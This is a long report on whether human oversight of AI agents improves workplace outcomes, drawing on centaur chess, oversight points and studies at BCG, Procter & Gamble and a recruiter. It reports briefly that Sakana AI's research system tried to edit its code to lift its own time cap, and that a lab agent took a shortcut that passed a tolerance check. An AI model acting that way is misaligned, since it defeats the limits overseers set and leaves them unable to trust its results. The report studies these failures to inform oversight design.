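# Human oversight of AI agents at work: evidence on whether it improves outcomes

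## Centaurs, AI agents and human oversight: what the terms mean

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal using software tools, rather than only answering in text. Human oversight of an agent means supervising it so that a person can notice, stop or correct its errors. Companies now give agents whole tasks, such as repairing a program or preparing a payment, and ask an employee to direct the work, check it and answer for the result. Whether the employee's involvement improves the result is an empirical question. Chess players faced a version of it in the late 1990s, in a game where results are scored and players are rated. The term "centaur", now popular in the field, comes from them.

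### Centaur chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost to the IBM computer Deep Blue in 1997. The following year, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a format he called "advanced chess", in which each player used a PC running a chess engine, a program that analyses positions and proposes moves. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalled that the engine guarded against tactical blunders, which left both players free to think about strategy. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, and he concluded that the machine had wiped out his advantage in calculation. Six games is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the idea that giving two people of unequal skill the same strong tool narrows the gap between them.

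Players came to call a human-computer pair a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. "Freestyle" tournaments then dropped most of the restrictions, so a team could include any number of people and computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners of one such event as two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. Their US ratings were 1685 and 1398, and some of the grandmasters they faced were rated about 1,000 points higher. The pair ran four chess engines on three ordinary computers. In the final they won 2.5 to 1.5 against a Russian grandmaster who had a strong colleague and computers of his own.

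Kasparov concluded from this that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and a worse process. A single tournament is thin support for a general rule, but there is better evidence for the part about process. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players across conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. Skill at playing with an engine was unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at ordinary chess.

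The claim that centaurs outplayed computers alone is shakier, because even in the centaurs' best years, their lead depended on how play was measured. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan (2013) compared 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 with almost exactly as many by engines playing without humans, using a later engine to judge the moves. When he ranked the performances by how often a player chose the judge's preferred move, freestyle teams held 8 of the top 10 places and 85 of the top 100. When he ranked them by average error size, freestyle teams did slightly worse than the engines.

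Chess engines then improved, and in a 2017 freestyle tournament an engine playing alone finished first while the best centaur came third. The engine Stockfish now has a rating of about 3653, according to the technology site TechSpot. That is nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 800 points below an opponent would score about one point in every hundred games, but engines and humans are rated in separate pools, so the comparison is rough.

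Correspondence chess gives the longest record of how the human contribution to centaur play has changed. Players have days for each move and the rules allow engines, so nearly every serious competitor is a centaur. The Washington Times (2016) reported that 87% of the games in the 28th world championship final were draws; the champion won four games and drew twelve. Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship with only two wins, one of them because of a clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards described how he used to win by out-researching opponents. In a 2017 game, for example, he played a prepared move whose strength both humans and engines had missed. Since engines adopted neural networks, he wrote, the main remaining hope of winning may be slow manoeuvring in positions with a fixed pawn structure.

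In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2025) recorded 126 draws and 10 wins in the 33rd final. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one competitor, and ten players shared the title. Differences between the human partners had therefore stopped deciding games. Because no engine competed alone, the result cannot settle whether the humans added anything, and well-played chess may simply tend towards a draw.

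Software has partly taken over even the job of managing several chess engines. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that the human in a centaur team mostly chose which engine to trust when engines disagreed. Researchers at DeepMind have combined up to ten chess engines in one program that makes this choice itself, and it played better than their earlier program AlphaZero.

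Chess is an unusually hard game for a human partner to contribute to. Kasparov noted that both players see all the information all the time, which exposes the game directly to computing power. In an office, however, a clerk may know from a phone call that a supplier has changed its bank, even though nothing in the accounting system shows it.

Researchers who studied management consultants borrowed the word "centaur" for a person who divides a job into parts for the human and parts for the AI. They used "cyborg" for a person who works back and forth with an AI throughout a task, with no fixed split.

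### AI agents and agent teams

At a company that receives several hundred invoices a week, a chatbot could explain to a clerk how to check an invoice, while an AI agent could open the mailbox, read each invoice, find the matching purchase order, compare prices and quantities, and prepare a payment. A finance manager would then approve the payment before any money leaves the account.

The language model is only one part of this arrangement. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe an agent as a configured system with four elements,

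S = (M, H, E, U).

Here M is the model, which proposes the next step. H is the harness, the surrounding software that supplies instructions, tools, memory, passwords and approval gates. E is the environment, here the mailbox, the accounting system and the bank's payment portal. U is the person or institution that delegates authority, here the company. Suppliers are not part of the formula because they delegate nothing, although a wrong payment affects them. The division matters for oversight because a firm can change how an agent behaves without changing the model. For example, removing the agent's access to the payment portal prevents it from making an unapproved payment, however good or bad the model is.

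Zhu and Cai's scale of delegated authority runs from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action that changes the outside world. At these levels, the invoice agent could suggest a match, draft a payment that the manager can delete, or pay the invoice.

The company hands over judgment as well as labour. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish delegating an action from delegating discretion, the judgment about how to get the task done. If an invoice is for €1,020 and the order was for €1,000, somebody has to decide whether the difference is a delivery charge or an overcharge. If the instructions don't cover this, the agent decides, and the manager may never learn that a decision was needed.

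An agent team is several AI agents working at the same time under one person. The agents may have separate tasks, with one handling invoices, another expense claims and a third overdue customer payments. Or they may share one task, with one agent reading the invoices, another matching them and a third preparing the payments. Sharing a task adds the risk that one agent will pass incomplete information to the next.

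### Where a person can oversee the work

The manager in the example has six opportunities to oversee the agent, and each gives a different view of the work.

| Point of oversight | What the manager does | What the manager can see | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Gives instructions, permissions and a payment limit | The task as written | How the agent will read an ambiguous instruction |
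| Approving the plan | Reads the proposed steps before work starts | The intended procedure | Changes the agent will make when an order is missing or a tool fails |
| Approving each action | Accepts or rejects each payment | Supplier, amount and the evidence on the screen | Evidence the agent never fetched, and the judgments behind the match |
| Monitoring | Watches the work and interrupts it | Actions as they happen | Which of many log entries matters, while there is still time to act |
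| Reviewing the result | Checks the finished batch | Payments and matches | The route the agent took to them |
| Investigating afterwards | Reconstructs a wrong payment | Logs, messages and the damage | Anything the system did not record, and often the reason for a choice |

Passi and Singh sort the same opportunities for oversight into steering before the work, monitoring during it (which includes approvals) and auditing after it. They illustrate the limits with software tests and their own fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing agents on ordinary research tasks.

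Limits that a person sets in advance may not hold. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research and capped the time each experiment could take. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the cap instead of making the experiments faster. An invoice agent allowed to change its own payment limit would present the same problem, so the manager's limit depends on how well the software enforces it.

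Checking only the result can miss a bad procedure. In the laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The lead researcher found the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps, and called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". On the next batch of flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer with no warning.

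Monitoring works better when the person knows what to look for. For a task about how flies walk, the same researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so he would have seen at a glance that something was wrong if the two lines had not alternated. But a check like this catches only some errors. One programming language in use there counts from zero and another from one, and an agent that overlooks the difference shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible. An error like this, which no failed test or warning reveals, is a silent defect.

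Investigating what agents did after the fact is difficult because there can be so much to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents had to find the two US presidential birthplaces that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Reviewers can't avoid this reading by asking an agent to explain itself, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

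These cases show how errors get past a supervisor but not how often, because they come from a handful of tests and one laboratory tasked with looking for failures. Passi and Singh argue more broadly that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see enough of what it does and have enough control over it. They observe that developers tend to give people a way to intervene but neglect the knowledge and visibility they need to use it well, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a readable account of the agent's work.

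Two common labels describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the AI cannot complete an action, such as a payment, until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the AI acts unless a person who is monitoring it steps in, so scheduled payments go out unless a manager stops them. If the manager does nothing, the first arrangement delays the payment and the second lets it through. Neither arrangement guarantees control. A manager who approves everything unread is still in the loop, and Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

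At least among people who build software, AI agents still usually need human approval. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals in 177 countries by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of those surveyed, 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, and 37% used them daily. Yet 63% said they rarely or never let an agent complete a task without human intervention, and 60% said their agents could not make unapproved changes to systems. Most (68%) preferred a single agent to a team of agents. The survey covers individuals in a field that adopts new tools early, so it probably overstates adoption among firms in general.

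### What "improves outcomes" can mean

Suppose a clerk working alone handles 90 of 100 invoices correctly, the agent alone handles 96, and the two together handle 94. Collaboration improves on the clerk's work by four invoices, but the company would have made fewer mistakes by using the agent alone.

Researchers have a word for each standard. Augmentation means that a human with an AI does better than the human alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. If Q stands for the quality of the result, the two conditions are:

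- augmentation: Q(human with AI) > Q(human alone)
- synergy: Q(human with AI) > the larger of Q(human alone) and Q(AI alone)

The invoice pair achieves augmentation without synergy. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, recommends that studies of human-AI teamwork measure all three conditions wherever the outcome permits, because a study that leaves out the AI working alone can show augmentation but not synergy. Some outcomes have no AI-only baseline. If a study measures how much a trainee clerk has learned, for example, the agent has no meaningful score of its own, so the study can test only for augmentation.

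This test for synergy can't be applied to the León match, because no engine played alone. The 2005 freestyle tournament is an example of synergy, because the winning amateurs finished ahead of Hydra, a chess supercomputer. By 2017, an engine could finish a tournament ahead of every centaur.

Evaluating oversight also requires comparing an agent with a supervisor to the same agent without one. The result can differ from those of the other comparisons. Suppose a weaker agent handles 80 invoices correctly alone and 88 under supervision, while the clerk still handles 90. The supervisor has improved the agent's work, but the company would make fewer errors if the clerk did the job by hand. The company might still prefer the supervised agent if it is faster or cheaper.

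Quality, speed and cost are separate outcomes, and a gain in one can come with a loss in another. A manager who opens every purchase order may catch two more errors in a hundred but delay every payment by a day. Serious errors need a separate count, because an error rate gives a €12 rounding mistake the same weight as €80,000 sent to a fraudster's account. A supervisor who catches only the serious errors may be worth the salary even if the error rate barely changes.

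Accountability means having to explain a result and bear its consequences, and a person can have it without any of these. The manager who approves each payment is accountable for it whether or not the screen showed enough to reveal a mistake, so having a named person for every payment does not necessarily reduce the number of wrong payments. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who is better placed to absorb the blame for a failure than to prevent it.

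## How companies divide work between people and AI, and what followed

The first large workplace experiments gave employees a chatbot that responded only when someone typed a request. Later experiments used AI agents that themselves edited documents or interviewed job applicants. The best-known experiments compared people working with an AI to people working without one, or to people working with a human partner. None tested the AI alone, so they cannot show whether people and AI together do better than either would alone.

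### Tasks the model could do, and one it could not

In 2023 the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) let researchers test GPT-4, then the most capable model available, on 758 of its consultants. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in writing prompts (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*).

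About half of the consultants invented a shoe for an underserved market and answered 18 questions about it, from brainstorming to customer segments to a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could answer such questions usefully. The other half advised a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. The financial spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when it had all the case materials.

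| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share of questions answered | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: share with the right answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: persuasiveness, 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

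On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 made the consultants faster and raised their grades by about 30%. The graders were business students who did not know which consultants had used AI. Consultants who had done worst on a warm-up task without AI gained the most, though the stronger half gained too. Trainee footwear designers later regraded the answers and found slightly larger gains. When they rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gain shrank to 12% to 14%.

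On the brand case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. Those who also received the training were the least accurate and spent the least time, which is consistent with relying more on the model. But the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

Graders who did not know which brand was correct found memos from consultants with GPT-4 more persuasive, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. Wrong memos averaged 5.3 without AI and roughly one and a half points more with GPT-4, which put them above correct memos written without AI, at 6.0. This comparison is rough because only about 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong. Still, a manager who judged these memos by the quality of their argument would have had little protection against the errors.

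GPT-4 failed the brand case in the researchers' own trials, so the consultants who used it and still got the right answer must have corrected or ignored it. But as a group, consultants with GPT-4 did worse on this case than those without AI, which means the combination failed even the test of augmentation, doing better than people alone. On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 did do better than those without AI. Nobody graded GPT-4's unedited answers to those tasks, however, so it is impossible to know whether the consultants improved its drafts, left them mostly unchanged or made them worse.

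The "jagged frontier" of the title is the boundary between tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, which is uneven because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. The researchers chose the brand case because GPT-4 struggled with it, so the experiment shows that AI can mislead skilled professionals but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

The boundary has also moved a long way since 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of tests of AI against human experts, concludes that AI has broadly overtaken the experts on bounded, well-specified tasks, but that humans are still more reliable over long tasks and better at knowing how far to trust their own answers. A current model might well solve the brand case. But experienced consultants, working on a familiar kind of problem, often failed to notice that the model was wrong, and that finding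 is less tied to GPT-4.

### Who chooses the task and who chooses the method

The averages for the AI groups combine very different ways of working. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, led by Steven Randazzo, of nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and 244 consultants. The number of consultants and the task both match the two AI groups in the brand case. The researchers sorted the consultants by who decided what needed doing and who decided how to do it.

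Centaurs, 14% of the total, made both decisions themselves. They did their own analysis and used GPT-4 for selected tasks, such as learning about an unfamiliar industry, looking up a method or polishing their own text.

Cyborgs, who made up 60% of participants, decided what to do but let GPT-4 shape much of how they did it. They broke the case into pieces, told the model to play a role, pointed out contradictions in its answers and asked it to check its own work.

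The remaining 27% of consultants let the AI decide both which tasks to do and how to do them. These "self-automators" supplied the data and instructions, then accepted the output with few or no changes. No consultant let the AI choose the tasks but kept control of how to carry them out.

Centaurs recommended the correct brand more often than cyborgs or self-automators. Centaurs and cyborgs both wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. The cyborgs' mistakes are particularly relevant to oversight because many cyborgs did try to check the model. They asked GPT-4 to validate its answer, and its confident justification sometimes persuaded them to accept a wrong one. Asking a model to validate its own answer adds no new evidence. In the brand case, the evidence that could have exposed the error was in the interview notes.

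The consultants chose their own way of working, and those who already understood the case may have felt less need of help, so the ranking does not prove that a self-automator would become more accurate by working as a centaur. The study also had only about 34 centaurs. Assigning consultants to the three modes at random would test this better.

Candelon and colleagues also report that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the field, cyborgs learned how to work with AI while keeping their existing expertise, and self-automators gained neither kind of skill. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the difference in accuracy. Consultants with GPT-4 spent around half an hour on the main brand case, which is too short to show a lasting change in expertise.

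All three groups had a human in the loop, and a company may find it hard to tell them apart. If it only measures how much employees edit the AI's output, a cyborg who questions the AI for an hour and then accepts its final draft would look the same as a self-automator who accepts the first draft.

### An AI in place of a colleague

A company may also want to know whether an AI can take the place of a second person. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment on this question at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Product developers and commercial staff worked on real problems from their own business units during a one-day online workshop. The later journal version covers 791 people. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. About half of the individuals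 and half of the pairs had a GPT-4 chatbot.

Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI. Compared with people working alone without it:

- pairs without AI scored about 6% higher
- individuals with AI scored about 10% higher
- pairs with AI also scored about 10% higher.

One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair made less difference, and that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

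*The Cybernetic Teammate* also separates the work into steps. Each person or pair wrote five ideas, picked one and developed it into a full proposal. AI raised the average quality of the five ideas but did not help people choose among them. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. A random choice would succeed 20% of the time. The AI groups still finished with better proposals because they were choosing from better ideas.

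People who had drafted with AI seem to have become worse at choosing, which is a problem for dividing work so that the AI drafts and the human chooses. The researchers suggest this happened because chatbots tend to praise a user's ideas, and because people may understand an idea less well if they did not work it out themselves. They did not test either explanation or control whether people used the chatbot to make the choice.

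The case for keeping the second person is stronger if a company wants one outstanding idea. About 15% of pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth of all submissions, compared with about 8% of individuals with AI and 6% of individuals without it. The difference between the two groups with AI falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

AI also supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague would normally bring. Research and development staff tended to write technical proposals and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Staff who did not usually develop products gained about as much from AI as the whole sample.

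A comparison with an AI working alone would have been especially useful, because many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. The chatbot might have scored almost as well on its own. The company also gave money to the Harvard institute behind the research, although blind judging and a plan registered in advance reduce the risk of bias.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested an agent that worked in the same document as its human partner, whereas the chatbot at Procter & Gamble only answered questions. They recruited 2,234 people in the United States to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in 40-minute sessions. Of these, 1,258 worked with a GPT-4o agent and 976 worked with another person. The agent could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate pictures. Only the human could submit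 an advertisement, so this was a human-in-the-loop arrangement.

Nearly 95% of the people working with the agent recognised that it was an AI, although nobody had told them. They sent 56% more messages than people with human partners did. More of these messages were instructions, suggestions and plans, and fewer were social. They also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and left 58% of the writing to the AI. They seem to have adjusted as they worked. When someone praised the agent's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points over the next few minutes.

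The main result was that people with an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements per person. This figure divides each human pair's output by two, because both members are counted. Another paper on the same platform, *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), counts 7,266 advertisements from 1,258 people who worked with an AI, apparently in the same sessions. If so, human pairs produced more in total, at about 7.6 advertisements per pair compared with 5.8 for each human-AI pair.

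The human pairs also had an extra step, because both partners had to confirm each submission. Ju and Aral acknowledge that they had no group of people working alone. Someone working alone might also have made 5.8 advertisements in 40 minutes, in which case the agent added nothing to output. The experiment shows that one person with an agent can replace part of a second employee's output, but it can't show how much the agent contributed.

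Human raters scored the AI teams' text about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their images about 0.1 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in how often people clicked, what each click cost or how long people read the report afterwards. Advertisements with better text got slightly more clicks, and the researchers estimate that the AI teams' advantage in text raised their click rate by about 1%. The AI teams' text also varied less across advertisements, which could matter to a company that wants a varied campaign.

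Teams whose messages stuck to the task made more highly rated advertisements, while teams that chatted with the agent made worse ones. In human pairs, though, social conversation was associated with higher output. Leaving more of the writing to the agent was associated with better text but fewer advertisements, and had no clear link to better images. These are correlations, and people who are good at making advertisements may also give clearer instructions, so telling everyone to keep their messages to the task might not improve their advertisements.

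### Separating the interview from the hiring decision

Companies can also give an AI agent one complete stage of the work and leave the decision that follows to a person. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with a recruitment firm filling real vacancies. The study randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. A human recruiter then assessed each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

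ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) identifies the firm as PSG Global Solutions and the jobs as entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications for 48 postings. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports that the researchers randomised 67,056 of these. The main comparison covers the 53,660 assigned to either a human or the AI, with no choice between them.

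The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews, 18% more people starting work and 18% more people staying for at least a month. Professional recruiters had not expected this result. The increases are relative, so if human interviews led to 100 offers, AI interviews with the same number of applicants would have led to about 112.

The 18% retention figure is the increase in the number of new hires who stayed for a month. The number who started work rose by the same proportion, so the share who stayed that long hardly changed. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a discussion of the study, also reports no significant difference in dismissals.

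The AI interviews may have helped by giving recruiters better information. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, published by Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, says the agents were better than humans at detecting signals relevant to hiring. Shorter waits may also have helped, since they give applicants less time to lose interest or take another job. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that applicants could book an AI interview sooner. When applicants had a choice, nearly four in five chose the AI.

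The arrangement also had drawbacks. Technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one. The extra reviewing offset some of the time they saved by not interviewing. Suppose a recruiter normally spends 15 minutes interviewing someone and 5 minutes reviewing the notes. With the agent, the recruiter spends no time interviewing and 10 minutes reviewing, which saves 10 minutes. If the interview normally took less than 5 minutes, the recruiter would lose time.

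The experiment supports splitting execution from decision because recruiters made the final choice in every group, so differences in their authority can't explain the difference in results. Henkel and Jabarian (2025) state in the trial's registered plan, *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, that the groups differ in who conducts the interview. The researchers also followed people into the job, which is a better test than asking recruiters whether they liked the interviews. Recruiters had some evidence that did not come from the agent, because applicants took a standardised test.

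But the experiment covers only half of the possible arrangements:

| | A human recruiter decides | An AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| **A human interviews** | Tested: the comparison group | Not tested |
| **An AI interviews** | Tested: 12% more offers, 18% more starts | Not tested |

A human made the decision in both of the tested arrangements. The results show that this company did better after delegating the interview, but not that the recruiters' judgment contributed to the improvement. An AI using the same interviews and test scores might have chosen better or worse people, so the arrangement achieved augmentation, but it is unknown whether it achieved synergy.

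Employers are already moving AI closer to hiring decisions. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, note that companies now widely use algorithms to assess applicants' recorded interview answers. A recruiter who still makes the final choice may then start from the AI's assessment rather than from the interview.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* points out that the hiring experiment also covers one firm, one country and one type of job. Averages can also hide differences between groups of applicants. The same review describes an audit of about 497,000 records of candidates matched to vacancies in a partly automated public employment service. The overall figures looked equal, but there were disparities by salary and age. Staying for a month is a weak measure of how well someone does the job.

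Interviewing also differs from many of the tasks that companies now give to agents, because a recruiter looks at the interview before the company commits to anything, whereas an agent that pays invoices or changes a database can do damage before anyone reviews the result. A bad interview may still lose an applicant the job. A company could measure the recruiters' own contribution by giving all applicants the same AI interview, letting recruiters decide on a random half and an AI decide on the rest, and comparing how the people they hired performed over the following year.

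## When a human and an AI together beat the better of the two

The workplace experiments could not test whether a human and an AI together beat the better of the two, because they did not measure the AI working alone. More than a hundred laboratory and medical experiments did. In those, the pair did better on average than the human alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Simple arithmetic shows how a competent reviewer can make a good AI's work worse.

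### The arithmetic of reviewing

Suppose an AI produces an output, a person reviews it, and the final version is either right or wrong. Three numbers then determine how the reviewer affects accuracy:

- a is the probability that the AI's output is right
- c is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer repairs
- f is the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils.

A final output can be right in two ways. Either the AI was right and the reviewer left it right, which happens with probability a(1 − f), or the AI was wrong and the reviewer repaired it, which happens with probability (1 − a)c. Adding these and subtracting a, the accuracy without a reviewer, gives

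gain = (1 − a)c − af.

A reviewer who repairs half of all errors and spoils 3% of correct outputs has c = 0.5 and f = 0.03. If the AI handles 90% of invoices correctly, 1,000 invoices contain 100 errors. The reviewer repairs 50 of them and spoils 27 of the 900 correct invoices, so accuracy rises by 2.3 points, to 92.3%. If the company then switches to a model that is right 98% of the time, only 20 errors remain. At the same rates, the reviewer repairs 10 of them and spoils about 29 of the 980 correct invoices, so accuracy falls by 1.9 points, to 96.1%.

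Review raises accuracy only if

c / f > a / (1 − a).

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right, and these odds climb steeply as a model approaches perfection.

| AI's accuracy | c must exceed f by a factor of | Highest tolerable f if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 98% | 49 | 1.0% |
| 99.5% | 199 | 0.25% |

Solving for a instead shows that this reviewer improves results when the AI's accuracy is below c / (c + f), or about 94%, and worsens them when it is above that. Both c and f will change as models improve. The errors that a better model still makes may be harder to spot, which would lower c, and reviewers may learn to overrule the model less often, which would lower f. A reviewer who approves everything has a c and f of zero, and so has no effect on accuracy.

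The formula counts only final results, so it leaves out the cost of the delay when a clerk questions a correct invoice and then pays it anyway. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious. At 98% accuracy, the reviewer above introduces about three times as many errors as they fix, so the review is still worthwhile if the average error fixed matters more than about three times as much as the average error introduced.

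### Averages across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons, or effect sizes, from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment scored the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. To combine different measures, such as accuracy and error size, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

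The typical human-AI combination did clearly better than humans alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. It did worse than the better of the human and the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so it did not achieve synergy.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the start. When the human alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone beat the human, adding the human made the result worse than the AI's (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks:

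| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Because the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference must come from c and f. To reach 90% on the birds, people must have ended up with the right answer on at least 63% of the images the AI got wrong, even if they made no mistakes on the images it got right. On the hotel reviews, they must have ended up with the wrong answer on at least 5% of the reviews the AI got right, even if they never corrected any of its mistakes. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

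The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as text or an image, combinations did slightly better (g = 0.19). The gain for creation is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between deciding and creating is statistically significant. One possible reason is that creative work often mixes ideas, which people may supply, with routine filling-in that an AI can do well. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the human and the AI each made the entire decision, and the human then made the final choice. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task, too few to show whether dividing the work helps.

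These experiments are dated, since they ended just as chatbots were coming into wide use, and most tested older systems that classify or predict. The average loss may also have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023.

A newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find, read and extract data from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI combinations again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. The two reviews' confidence intervals overlap, so generative AI has not necessarily made this shortfall larger.

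In the newer review, experiments that divided the work between human and AI showed more synergy than those that did not. These experiments may also differ in other ways, and the researchers treat this result as a hypothesis to test. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Because the review includes only peer-reviewed papers, it lags behind the newest models, and its averages do not separate chatbots from agents that carry out long tasks.

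### Learning and conversation

The averages may also reflect how researchers design their experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded whether participants had a chance to learn. In the typical study, people did about 30 trials in one session with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants feedback on which answers were correct.

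Synergy was somewhat higher in the studies with feedback (g = 0.12) than in those without it (g = −0.17), though the evidence for a difference is weak. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right, and so learn when to believe it.

The positive figure for explanations with feedback is based on 24 effect sizes and is compatible with no synergy. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the ones that offered it may have differed in other ways. The more practical problem for an employer is that feedback at work is often slow or missing. A clerk who approves a wrong payment may not find out until a supplier complains months later, and may never find out about a good match they rejected.

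Being able to question the AI may also matter. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They answered some questions alone and others while chatting with a language model. Alone, they were right 55.5% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama-3.1-8B. People chatting with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Even chatting with Llama raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points, and people improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

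Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received the AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. The advice helped people when the AI was right, but on every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of AI, so conversation may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, a manager who sees a proposed payment with an "approve" button is more like the people who could not reply to the AI than the people who could converse with it.

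The researchers also found that skill at working with an AI overlaps only partly with skill at solving problems alone. Krakowski and colleagues found much the same among chess players. The best employee at a task may therefore not be the best person to review an AI doing it.

### Why confidence is not enough

Following whichever partner is more confident does not guarantee a benefit from working together. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that no rule of this kind can guarantee one, even if both partners judge their own confidence perfectly.

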